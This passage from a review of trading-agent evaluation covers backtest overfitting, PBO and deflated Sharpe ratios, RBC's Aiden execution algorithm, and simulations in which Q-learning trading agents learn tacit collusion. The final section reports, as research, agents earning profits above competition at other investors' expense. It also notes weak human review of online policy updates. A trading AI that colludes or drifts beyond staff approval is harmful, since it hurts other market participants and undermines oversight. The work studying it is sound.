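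Even a backtest that charges commission can assume prices nobody could get. A common mistake is to let the policy read the closing price and then buy at it, although the market has shut by the time that price is final. A day's delay can matter, as it did for the momentum rule in the Taiwanese study. Another mistake is to ignore the gap between the highest price buyers offer (the bid) and the lowest price sellers accept (the ask). With a bid of $99.95 and an ask of $100.05, an investor who buys and immediately sells loses 0.1%, but a backtest that uses one price for both trades records no loss.

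Large orders also move the price, an effect called *market impact*. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares at 10.00 dollars and another 1,000 at 10.05. Someone who buys all 2,000 pays an average of 10.025 dollars per share, but a simple backtest assumes a price of 10.00 for every share. The purchase may also lead other traders to raise their prices, and historical data cannot show how they would have reacted. A policy trained with this kind of backtest learns that large orders cost no more per share than small ones.

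Better data and stricter trading rules can fix most of these errors, although correcting for market impact requires a model of how prices respond to trades. None of these changes corrects for selection bias.

### The best of many runs

Developers of a trading policy usually train many versions, with different hyperparameters, inputs and seeds. Suppose they test 50 configurations on one year of daily returns, and none has any skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured annual ratios will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 (1 divided by the square root of the number of years). A single configuration has only a 2% chance of scoring above 2, but the best of 50 independent configurations scores about 2.2 on average, which many investors would consider excellent.

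| Configurations without skill | Average best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | Average best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

An ordinary significance test gives little protection. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 passes.

Real configurations resemble each other, so 50 of them may amount to far fewer independent attempts. Running each configuration with several seeds can raise the number. Xu and colleagues give the example of a researcher who runs 12 configurations five times each. If the researcher picks the best single run instead of the configuration with the best average, the choice is among 60 runs rather than 12 configurations. The same applies to a deep reinforcement learning team that trains several seeds and keeps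 the best one.

The usual defense is a *hold-out*, a final stretch of data reserved for testing. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons why this often fails. Researchers already know roughly what markets did in the reserved period, and that knowledge can influence the design. If the hold-out is short, a good strategy can fail or a bad one can pass by luck. A hold-out test also doesn't account for how many configurations the researchers tried, a number they almost never report when they publish a backtest.

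### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues propose estimating the *probability of backtest overfitting* (PBO), which is the probability that the configuration with the best result in the data used for selection ranks below the median configuration in the data used for testing. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Put the returns of all $N$ configurations in a table, with one row for each period and one column for each configuration.
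2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, in order of time.
3. Use half of the blocks for selection and the other half for testing, and repeat this for every possible choice of blocks. Four blocks, A to D, give six splits: select on AB and test on CD, select on AC and test on BD, and so on. Sixteen blocks give 12,870.
4. In each split, find the configuration with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection half. Let $r$ be its rank in the testing half, counting up from the worst, and calculate

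$$\omega = \frac{r}{N+1}, \qquad \lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$$

5. The PBO is the share of splits in which $\lambda$ is zero or less.

With 50 configurations, if the best one from the training half ranks 40th from the bottom in the testing half, then $\omega = 0.78$ and $\lambda = 1.29$. If it ranks 10th from the bottom, $\lambda = -1.41$, and the split counts toward overfitting.

Each block is used both to select a strategy and to test it, and the two halves are always the same size, so their Sharpe ratios are about equally precise. Keeping the rows of a block together preserves short-term patterns such as weekly cycles. The method uses only the returns, so it works for a neural network as well as for a simple rule. If selection adds nothing, the selected strategy ranks in the bottom half of strategies on the test data about as often as in the top half, and the PBO is around 50%.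 Bailey and colleagues describe a PBO of 5% as a customary limit for accepting a strategy.

A demonstration of the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) used 1,000 days of random prices and 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on a fixed day each month. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the other versions put the chance that the best version's true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. The PBO was 55%, correctly indicating that the result was luck. Adding a real monthly pattern to the prices raised the best Sharpe ratio only a little, to 1.54, but lowered the PBO to 13%.

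Even when the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is low, the winning configuration can lose money. It can rank above the median in every split simply because most of the others lose more. A high PBO can be a false alarm when all the configurations are good and nearly equal. The estimate comes out too low if researchers leave out failed attempts, and they can also distort it by adding configurations that were bound to fail. Any errors in costs or data carry over into the PBO, and it covers only the kinds of market in the sample. Bailey and colleagues warn against choosing a strategy by its PBO, because the search would then overfit the PBO itself.

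### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, address the same problem by raising the score that the winner has to beat. The first step is to estimate the best Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce among $N$ independent attempts:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma_E)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma_E\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

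Here $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the attempts, $\gamma_E$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and $e$ is about 2.718. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. For 50 attempts, the bracket equals 0.423 × 2.05 + 0.577 × 2.44 = 2.28, slightly above the exact figure of 2.25.

The second step compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, $\widehat{SR}$, with this threshold:

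$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\,\widehat{SR}+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\,\widehat{SR}^2}}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are for a single period, such as a day. The skewness $g_3$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis $g_4$ measures how often extreme returns occur, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Frequent extreme returns and negative skewness both increase the denominator, which lowers the result for the same margin above the threshold.

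Suppose the best of 50 configurations has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 252 trading days, its returns are normally distributed, and the annual ratios of the 50 have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the square root of 252 gives a daily ratio of 0.157 and a threshold of 0.143. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then 59%, which means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equaled the threshold would have produced a lower Sharpe ratio than this one 59% of the time. That is weak evidence of skill. If the researcher had tried only this configuration and compared it with zero, the result would have been 99%. To reach 95% after 50 attempts, the best configuration would need an annual Sharpe ratio of almost 4.

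The deflated Sharpe ratio tests the selected policy's score, while the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) tests the process that selected it. The PBO requires the returns from every attempt. The deflated ratio needs only summary figures and an estimate of how many attempts were effectively independent, but an estimate that is too low makes the policy look better than it should. Both require a complete log of the attempts, so a team has to start the log before it begins searching.

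### A trial on cryptocurrency agents

Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, used the PBO to reject overfitted agents. Their policies traded ten cryptocurrencies every five minutes. The state contained the cash balance, holdings, prices and six market indicators for each coin. The action was how much of each coin to buy or sell, and the reward was the change in the portfolio's value after a 0.3% charge on each trade. The researchers assumed every order went through at the market price.

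They trained the policies on data from February to April 2022 and tested them from May 1 to June 27, when the crypto market crashed twice. For each algorithm, they tried 50 of the 2,700 possible hyperparameter combinations. They cut the training period into five parts and used each pair of parts in turn for validation, giving ten splits. They then averaged each combination's validation returns over the splits. Finally, they cut the resulting table into 14 blocks and calculated the PBO, with 10% as the limit for acceptance.

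This averaging departs from the original method. Each row of the table mixes returns from several dates, so the blocks no longer represent separate market periods. That may have made the rankings look more stable than they were.

They also tested two PPO agents with more conventional validation. One used a single validation period, and the other used standard cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and holds out each part once. TD3 and SAC are actor-critic methods; TD3 refines DDPG, and SAC encourages varied actions.

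| Strategy | PBO | Result at the 10% limit | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, every pair of parts | 8.0% | Accepted | −35.0% |
| PPO, standard cross-validation | 7.9% | Accepted | −55.5% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Accepted | −59.1% |
| PPO, single validation period | 17.5% | Rejected | −49.4% |
| SAC | 21.3% | Rejected | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of each coin | – | – | −47.8% |
| S&P index of cryptocurrencies | – | – | −50.8% |

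Gort and colleagues concluded that less overfitted agents earned higher returns. The table supports this only for the PPO agent trained with their own method, which lost about 13 percentage points less than a portfolio with equal amounts of each coin. The agent with the lowest PBO lost 55.5%, which was worse than the result of one of the rejected agents. TD3 passed the test but did almost as badly as SAC, which failed. All five agents would have failed at the 5% limit that Bailey and colleagues mention. Results from five agents over one 58-day period are not enough to show whether the filter works.

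The test also has look-ahead bias. The agents sold everything when an index of crypto volatility rose above about 90. The researchers set that threshold to the index's average during the two crashes, both in the test period. The equal-weight portfolio did not use this rule, so part of PPO's lead over it may come from hindsight. The rule does not explain PPO's lead over the other agents, which also used it.

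The Taiwanese study gives more reason to be cautious about choosing agents by their validation scores, because tuning improved those scores much more than it improved the test results. Choosing among agents can also achieve little if the trained policies barely trade. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, ran TD3 and SAC agents on four US shares from October 2022 to April 2023. On Netflix, both returned 42.9%, compared with 43.1% for buying and holding the share. On Amazon, both lost 13.2%, compared with a 13.3% loss for buy-and-hold. The agents had in effect learned to buy and hold, so their gain on Netflix is not evidence of skill in timing trades.

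### What the recent critiques found

Most recent work on evaluation concerns agents built on large language models, which read news and company reports to decide whether to buy or sell. These agents pose the same evaluation problems as other learned policies, plus the problem of what the model remembers from its training.

The best-known example is FinMem, an agent that stores market information in layers of memory. Its developers reported a gain of 23.26% on Microsoft shares over six months. Nguyen and Pham report that this gain became a loss of 22.04% when Li and colleagues tested FinMem over a period about two months longer and included trading costs. Nguyen and Pham consider a reversal of that size consistent with overfitting.

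The longer window and the costs may not explain the whole reversal. Li and colleagues also reran FinMem over the original six months with two other language models. It lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o, while buy-and-hold gained 21.2%. They charged a commission of only half a cent a share, with a minimum of 99 cents an order. The result therefore also depended on the model or on chance differences between runs. Xu and colleagues found another weakness in the original study. FinMem's developers had chosen its risk setting based on its return in the test period.

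When Li and colleagues extended their tests to two decades and more than 100 shares, most of the advantage that earlier papers reported for language-model agents disappeared. The agents traded too cautiously in rising markets and took heavy losses in falling ones.

Short backtests can produce very high Sharpe ratios. The TradingAgents paper reported ratios between 5.60 and 8.21 on three large technology shares, over three months in which those shares rallied. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over three months has a standard deviation of about 2, so even in a flat market, the best of 50 configurations without skill would have a ratio of about 4.5 on average.

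Surveys disagree about how common these weaknesses are, partly because they apply different standards. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, counted 80 systems tested by trading in a backtest, simulation or live market. Of these, 47 reported explicit trading costs, 48 reported controls for survivorship and 50 split their data consistently by time. Xu and colleagues required complete documentation, and none of the 18 papers they reviewed met their standard on costs, choice of shares or timing of information. None applied the PBO, the deflated Sharpe ratio or any other correction for multiple attempts. Xu and colleagues selected the papers to compare different designs, so the results are not estimates for the whole field. Incomplete reporting also does not prove that a result is false.

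Not every pattern in past returns is a product of selection. Zhu and Cai describe one large replication project in which most of 452 published patterns failed to replicate and another in which almost all of 319 did replicate. The projects differed in their definitions, samples and thresholds.

### Testing on markets that nobody has seen

The simplest way to prevent look-ahead is to fix the policy first and test it on a later period. For a language model, the test has to start after its training data ends. The benchmark StockBench does this with shares in the Dow Jones index from March 2025 onward, and Nguyen and Pham report that most agents failed to beat buy-and-hold on it. A test period works best the first time it is used, because developers who see the score, revise the agent and test it again on the same months are selecting on the test data. A new period also brings different market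 conditions, so a drop in performance does not prove that the agent's earlier success came from memory.

In live paper trading, the agent continuously receives current prices and records its decisions before anyone knows the outcome, but it trades imaginary money. Xu and colleagues note that two such benchmarks, LiveTradeBench and DeepFund, left out transaction fees. Paper trading also cannot show whether real orders would have gone through at the recorded prices or how far they would have moved the market.

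Short test periods also make results unreliable. Agent Market Arena tested four agent designs with five language models, but only over August and September 2025. Over two months, the standard deviation of a measured annual Sharpe ratio is about 2.4, so even a large difference between two agents could be luck. Showing that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 is better than zero takes about 2.7 years of daily returns, even if it is the only strategy tested. A team that retrains its policy every month would replace it more than 30 times in that period.

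Synthetic markets let researchers test trading agents without waiting for new market data. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses nine possible futures that branch off from real data in July 2026 and run to the end of 2035. Each follows a crisis, such as a sovereign debt crisis or a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. A team of AI agents wrote the scenarios and set price levels for the end of each stage, and a program filled in the daily movements with random noise. Two agent frameworks, each tested with two language models, traded 15 assets in every future, for 36 runs in all.

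The four agents' ranking on historical data poorly predicted their ranking in these futures. The median rank correlation was −0.8, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, although with only four agents, a few changes in rank alter the correlation sharply. The agent that ranked first on historical data came first in only one future. A portfolio rebalanced to equal weights every ten trading days beat 31 of the 36 runs.

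That comparison depends partly on how the researchers built the simulated scenarios. Rebalancing every ten days returned 70% on average, while buying equal amounts and never trading again returned 22%. Luo and colleagues caution that their method of steering prices toward fixed levels may favor rebalancing, so the gap is not an estimate for real markets. They ran each combination once, assigned no probabilities to the scenarios, and did not fit how the assets move together to real data. The agents' trades also had no effect on prices.

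The benchmark did reveal a fault that a supervisor watching only returns would have missed. The agents were supposed to keep discovering and testing new trading signals. During the energy crisis, one agent's library of signals shrank to zero and its holdings drifted toward equal weights, yet it still gained 86%.

A small live account can measure what these tests leave out, including actual fills, costs and operational failures. But Zhu and Cai point out that even an audited live record does not show whether the strategy would work with more money, or whether its return came from skill or luck.

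## Executing client orders at banks

A fund manager who decides to buy 10,000 shares usually passes the order to a bank or broker, which has to complete it within a set time at the lowest possible cost. Traders call this task order execution. The broker splits the order into many smaller ones and chooses the timing and price of each. A *market order* trades at once at whatever prices are on offer. A *limit order* sets the worst acceptable price, so it may cost less, but it may also wait unfilled while the market price gets worse.

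Suppose each purchase raises its own price by one cent per 1,000 shares. Buying 10,000 shares at once then adds 10 cents a share, or $1,000. Splitting the order into ten purchases of 1,000 adds one cent a share, or $100, if the price recovers between purchases. But buying slowly risks the price rising for unrelated reasons before the order is complete. Schnaubelt (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning for the optimal placement of cryptocurrency limit orders*, traces mathematical models of this problem back to 1998. These models require explicit assumptions about how prices respond to trades. A policy can instead learn by trial and error, but the simulator it trains in must then respond to trades realistically.

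### Two measures of cost

*Implementation shortfall* is the difference between the market price when the client decided to trade and the price the client actually got. Brokers often start from the *arrival price*, the market price when they receive the order, because they have no control over earlier delays. The *volume-weighted average price* (VWAP) is the average price of all trades in the market over the period, with larger trades counting for more:

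$$\text{VWAP} = \frac{\sum_j p_j v_j}{\sum_j v_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the price of trade $j$ and $v_j$ is the number of shares. *Slippage* is the gap between the client's average price and the chosen benchmark.

For example, a client might place an order to buy 10,000 shares when the market price is $50.00. For simplicity, the broker in this example pays the market's average price in each period.

| Period | Average price | Shares traded in the market | Shares bought for the client |
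|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.02 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | $50.08 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | $50.12 | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| Whole order | $50.088 (VWAP) | 100,000 | 10,000, at an average of $50.068 |

The client paid 6.8 cents a share more than the arrival price, a shortfall of $680. The same order looks good against the VWAP, because the client paid 2 cents a share less than the market average, saving $200. If the broker had bought 10% of the market's volume in each period, it would have matched the VWAP exactly, and the shortfall would have been $880.

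The VWAP can also hide the broker's own effect on prices. If the broker's buying raises every price in the period by 10 cents, the client's average price and the VWAP both rise by 10 cents. The slippage stays the same, although the client pays $1,000 more. A reward that depends only on the VWAP does not penalize a policy for this kind of impact.

### Why execution suits reinforcement learning

Execution avoids several problems that portfolio agents face. The client has already decided what to trade, so the policy doesn't have to predict which shares will do well over the coming months. An order lasts minutes or hours, and a busy broker handles many of them, so developers have many more complete episodes for training and testing. A VWAP benchmark removes much of the market's movement from the result, since a general fall in prices lowers the benchmark too. Each purchase also affects later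 decisions, because it uses up shares on offer and reduces the number the broker still has to buy in the remaining time.

Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of selling 100,000 shares in an hour. The state includes the shares and minutes left, the price, the gap between bid and ask, and the orders waiting in the market. The action is how many shares to sell now. The reward is the price received, minus penalties for moving the market and for the risk of holding unsold shares. People choose the size of the penalties and so decide how quickly the policy will sell.

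The best-known early example is a 2006 study by Yuriy Nevmyvaka and colleagues of selling blocks of shares on NASDAQ. Their policy had a few minutes to sell each block and chose the price of a limit order at a handful of decision points. Any shares left at the end were sold at the market price. Schnaubelt reports that the policy reduced the shortfall on three stocks compared with placing one limit order and leaving it unchanged. That baseline never reacts to the market, so the result does not show that the policy would beat a broker's existing algorithm.

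Schnaubelt's own backtest used 18 months of cryptocurrency data. PPO had the lowest shortfall in 89% of the combinations of market and test period, and it cut total costs by up to 38% compared with one immediate market order. Part of the saving came from lower exchange fees, because the policy tended to use limit orders and the exchanges charged less for them. A bank trading shares would face different fees.

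*Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* (Hafsi and Vittori, 2024) trains its policy in ABIDES, a simulator of many interacting artificial traders, to get around the limits of historical data. Vittori works at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, but the experiment took place entirely in simulation.

### How RBC's Aiden trades

RBC Capital Markets, the investment-banking arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, launched its Aiden platform in October 2020 for clients trading US and Canadian shares (RBC Capital Markets, 2020). The first algorithm is designed to beat or match the VWAP. A second, Aiden Arrival, announced in November 2022, is designed to reduce slippage against the arrival price (RBC Capital Markets, 2022). Hilton, one of the bank's European trading executives, writes in *RBC's Aiden VWAP* that the VWAP algorithm is also live in the UK and Europe.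 *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, a Risk.net article, reports that the bank plans to extend the technology to currencies and interest-rate products.

According to RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research institute, Aiden's state has several hundred inputs. Some summarize the market, such as recent price changes and the balance between buy and sell orders. Others track how aggressively Aiden has traded and how many shares remain. Developers scale the inputs so that one policy can handle both cheap and expensive shares. The full list is secret. Taylor, a former Borealis researcher, calls the inputs core trade secrets in the slide presentation *Reinforcement Learning* and notes that even the researchers knew only some of them.

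Aiden chooses how aggressively to trade, from withdrawing orders and waiting to buying immediately at the sellers' price. Separate software turns this choice into orders. The network gives each level of aggressiveness a probability and the system draws one at random according to these probabilities, so Aiden can act differently in identical situations.

The reward depends on the gap between Aiden's prices and the market VWAP. RBC's patent application, Burhani, Mudassir and colleagues (2019), in *Trade Platform with Reinforcement Learning*, gives one possible formula. For a purchase, let $D_n$ be the policy's average price so far minus the market's, divided by the average gap between bid and ask (the spread). The reward at step $n$ is then

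$$R_n = \frac{1}{10}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{n-1} - D_n - \mu}{\sigma},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the policy's past improvements. The clip function replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Suppose the policy's average price falls from half a spread above the market's to a quarter of a spread above it. The improvement is 0.25, and with $\mu = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.4$ the reward is 0.05.

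Clipping limits the influence of extreme results on training, but it also means that a very bad step is penalized no more than an ordinary bad one. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, four steps that each improve the result by 0.1 of a spread receive a total reward of 0.4. A fifth step that worsens the result by 0.6 of a spread reduces that total by only 0.1. The policy finishes with a reward of 0.3, although the five steps leave the client 0.2 of a spread worse off.

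In the patent application, the policy receives an added reward of −1, ten times the largest ordinary penalty, when it runs far ahead of or far behind its trading schedule. The application covers a range of possible designs, so the live system may use a different reward.

RBC Borealis trains Aiden with PPO in a simulated market built from historical trading data. To speed up training, it can have several agents compete in the same simulation and learn from one another. According to *RBC to Expand AI-Based Trading Platform* (Basar, 2021), RBC was still testing the platform during the market turmoil of March 2020. The bank says Aiden maintained its performance then, but that was seven months before the client launch.

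### Retraining, explanation and supervision

Hilton writes that Aiden learns "both during and after the trade", which could mean two things. The network may stay fixed but adapt to new market data within an order, because its recurrent connection carries information from one step to the next. Or RBC may update the network while it is trading. The patent application describes such a system, in which running agents send their experience to a shared master model and the platform passes changes to the other agents, sometimes within seconds. The policy that completes an order could then differ from the one that began it, and staff could not approve every version in advance.

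RBC's launch announcements and technical article do not give a retraining schedule or explain how staff approve an update. The bank presents the reduced need for manual changes as an advantage, but the time those changes took also allowed for review. Shary Mudassir, then co-head of global electronic trading, told Basar that changes to older algorithms could take weeks or months to build and deploy.

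RBC has built a tool called Aiden Insights to explain Aiden's actions. In 2021, RBC planned to offer it as a portal where clients could see the reasons for those actions in real time. Hilton later described an initial version that RBC's staff use to explain the actions to clients. Neither account describes how the tool produces its explanations or how RBC checks them. Clients who hear the explanations from RBC's staff have little means of checking them independently.

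Hilton also says Aiden has discretion "within guardrails" but does not list them. The patent application describes one possible limit, a scheduler that keeps trading within a band around the usual pattern of volume over the day. The −1 reward is a weaker control than a guardrail, because it trains the policy to stay within the band but cannot stop it from leaving.

The patent application allows for steps shorter than a second, so human control is limited to choosing the share, the quantity and the time window, and to safeguards such as the pre-trade limits and kill switches that regulators require.

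### JPMorgan's LOXM and newer systems

JPMorgan's LOXM is an earlier example, from 2017. Citing press reports from that year, Schnaubelt notes that JPMorgan and the broker Instinet already used reinforcement learning to execute orders. This evidence is weaker than what RBC provides for Aiden, because it supports the claim that the firms used reinforcement learning but doesn't give the policy's state, action or reward.

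Newer examples can be hard to classify. In November 2026, Lyudvig interviewed Alex Voitenok of Acadian about AI-driven execution with human oversight (*AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*). Acadian is an asset manager, not a bank, and its "AI-driven" execution may not use reinforcement learning. The name Aiden is also ambiguous now, because it refers to more than RBC's trading algorithm. American Banker's *Bobby Grubert is moving AI from a tool to a collaborator* describes Aiden as the foundation of RBC's generative AI in capital markets, with tools for more than 8,000 employees. Growing use of those tools does not show that more clients use the trading algorithm.

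### Whether finance has a documented deployment

Rawat counts no confirmed deployments in finance and classifies the study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues as a historical backtest. RBC says Aiden has been available to clients since 2020. Both can be right, because a company can use a policy without publishing enough for outsiders to judge it. Aiden only partly meets Rawat's documentation requirements.

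| What Rawat requires | What RBC has made public about Aiden |
|---|---|
| What the policy controlled | How aggressively to trade at each step, while separate software creates the orders |
| How it reached production | Training in simulation and testing in March 2020, followed by the client launch |
| Guardrails and fallbacks | General references to guardrails, with no detailed list or fallback |
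| How the developers measured its effect | A "standardized evaluation framework", without published figures |

At the launch, RBC said the VWAP algorithm had significantly reduced slippage in the US market under this framework, which it described as designed to eliminate bias. The announcement does not give the size of the reduction, the number of orders or the algorithm used for comparison. Aiden also won an industry award from the research firm Celent. RBC Capital Markets announced the award in *Award highlights innovative, collaborative approach to deliver a real-world AI solution* (2021), which also contains no performance figures.

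Rawat's count is also limited because the survey leaves trade execution to other reviews. Aiden's absence therefore does not mean that Rawat examined RBC's claim and rejected it. Rawat attributes the lack of finance deployments to the cost and danger of live experiments, the difficulty of randomizing real decisions and the shortage of fast feedback. These obstacles apply more to portfolio management than to execution, where a broker usually knows the result of an order within a day and can randomly assign similar orders to two algorithms. Commercial secrecy is probably a larger obstacle to publishing the results.

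### What a client would need to see

The most useful evidence would be a randomized comparison between Aiden and the bank's ordinary algorithm for the same benchmark. The bank would assign orders at random before trading starts, so that traders could not send the easy ones to one algorithm and the hard ones to the other. All orders for the same share on the same day should go to the same algorithm, because they affect each other's prices.

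The results should include shares that the algorithm failed to buy. Suppose it buys 8,000 of 10,000 shares at 5 cents above the arrival price, and the price then rises to 40 cents above it. A report on the completed trades alone would show a cost of 5 cents a share. If the client has to buy the other 2,000 at the new price, the average for the full order is 12 cents.

Exchange fees can also make the broker's interests differ from the client's. In a report on how it routes orders, RBC Capital Markets (2025) discloses that the credits it receives from one exchange may exceed the fees it pays there. A client should therefore ask who keeps such credits and whether they affect which exchange the broker chooses.

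Small savings take many orders to measure. Suppose slippage varies between orders with a standard deviation of 10 basis points (0.1%), and the new algorithm saves half a basis point on average, or $25 on a $500,000 order. A test would need about 6,300 independent orders for each algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5% significance level. A large broker could collect that many orders much sooner than an investor could establish that a portfolio agent has skill. The client should also see the average slippage on the worst 5% of orders, especially if the training reward limits the penalty for a very bad step.

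The records should show which version of the policy handled each order and list every guardrail intervention, override and halt. If RBC updates the policy often, 6,300 orders could involve many versions. Their average performance would be evidence about RBC's process for building and updating Aiden, but a recent version could still perform much worse than that average.

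## Trading agents that learn to collude in simulated markets

A bank can use its own order records to compare execution algorithms, but not to find out what happens when several firms' learning algorithms trade the same asset and adapt to each other. Economists worry that such algorithms will learn to compete less, which would raise their owners' profits at other traders' expense. Antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, but these algorithms can learn to compete less without either.

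The idea that trading agents could learn to collude comes from research on retail prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simulated firms set prices repeatedly using Q-learning, a simple value-based method. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Their prices settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one program cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The retaliation made undercutting unprofitable. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew but was still substantial with three or four.

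### The simulated market

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) applied this approach to a financial market. In each period, traders exchange an asset that expires when the period ends, like an option on its last day. Two informed traders know what it will be worth at expiry. Noise traders buy and sell at random. "Information-insensitive" investors ignore news and buy more when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sees only the combined orders of the informed and noise traders. It sets a price that keeps its inventory small and stays close to the asset's value.

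An informed trader earns $(v-p)x$, where $v$ is the final value, $p$ is the price and $x$ is the quantity bought. Each purchase raises the price for both traders, so both would earn more if both bought less. Suppose the asset is usually worth $10, both traders know it is worth $13 today, and every 1,000 units bought raise the price by $1.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
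| Both compete | 1,000 | 1,000 | $12.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both hold back | 750 | 750 | $11.50 | $1,125 | $1,125 |
| Only B holds back | 1,125 | 750 | $11.88 | $1,266 | $844 |

Each trader gains when both show restraint, but would gain more if only that trader abandoned it. Restraint leaves the price further from the true value of $13, so whoever sells to the two traders gets less.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale between competition and a perfect cartel:

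$$\Delta = \frac{\pi_C - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the trained traders' average profit, $\pi_M$ is the profit of a cartel, and $\pi_N$ is the competitive profit, earned at the Nash equilibrium, where no trader can gain by changing only its own order. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, an index of 0.75 corresponds to a profit of $1,094 per trader, about 9% above the competitive level.

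The informed traders in these simulations store what they learn in a table, not a deep network. Each row is a state, made up of the last price, the last value and the current value, and each column is an order size. With 31 prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right]$$

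Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the next state, and $\rho$ is the discount factor, set at 0.95. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.01, so each new result counts for 1% of the updated entry. The program chooses order sizes at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest entry. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until no trader's strategy had changed for a million periods.

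### Punishment triggered by prices

With little random trading and many information-insensitive investors, the collusion index averaged about 0.75, and the informed traders earned about 10% more than they would have under competition. These traders could not see each other's orders, but the last price was a good indication of how aggressively both had traded. Once trained, they placed small orders after moderate price moves and large orders after bigger ones.

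Dou and colleagues tested this response by adding unexpected orders to the market. Adding 0.25% of an informed trader's average order had no effect on later trading. Adding 2.5%, 11.5% or 15% led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker reaction in the period after that. When they removed the last price from the state, the index fell to zero.

The programs reached this pattern without reasoning about their rivals. Early in training, large orders look best because they do well against a rival that trades at random. Once both programs place large orders, profits drop and the table entries for those orders fall. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learn that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. Small orders lead to another moderate move, so the pattern sustains itself. After a big move, a large order still has the highest entry, so the programs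 place large orders, which works as a punishment.

### A learning bias that the traders share

Heavy random trading makes the last price a poor guide to the rival's orders, so traders can no longer punish each other based on price. A shortage of information-insensitive investors has the same effect, because the market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders. Informed traders have to trade cautiously to protect their information, and random orders dominate the price. The informed traders still earned more than the competitive profit. When Dou and colleagues forced one of them to place a larger order, it gained at the other's expense, and the other did not react.

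The cause is a flaw in how the programs correct their mistakes. Suppose the two traders in the example each buy 1,000 units and noise traders buy 3,000 more. The price rises to $15, and each informed trader loses $2,000. If each had bought 750 units, each would have lost $1,125. After enough losses like this, the program stops choosing large orders, so it never sees the results that would correct an entry that has fallen too low. Lucky gains can push an entry too high, but the program then keeps choosing that order, and later results bring the entry back down. Results vary most for large orders, so the programs tend to undervalue them. Because the traders share this bias, they all place smaller orders and benefit.

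| | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little random trading and many information-insensitive investors | Heavy random trading, or few such investors |
| Reaction to a larger order by one trader | Both trade aggressively | None |
| Effect of more random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of valuing future profit more | More collusion | Almost none |
| Effect of more informed traders | Less collusion | Less collusion |

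Under both mechanisms, more collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. In the market with little random trading, the information-insensitive investors lost about 108 units of money per period to the two informed traders. Collusion raised the traders' profits 10% above the competitive level, so it accounts for about 10 of the 108 units, and the investors would have lost the rest under competition too.

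### Whether the result is an artifact

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which to him means a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues instead define it by behavior, saying that traders collude if they earn more than the competitive profit and each could gain briefly, at the others' expense, by trading differently. Calvano and colleagues also require a system of reward and punishment, and Dou and colleagues accept that the learning bias may not count as collusion under that definition.

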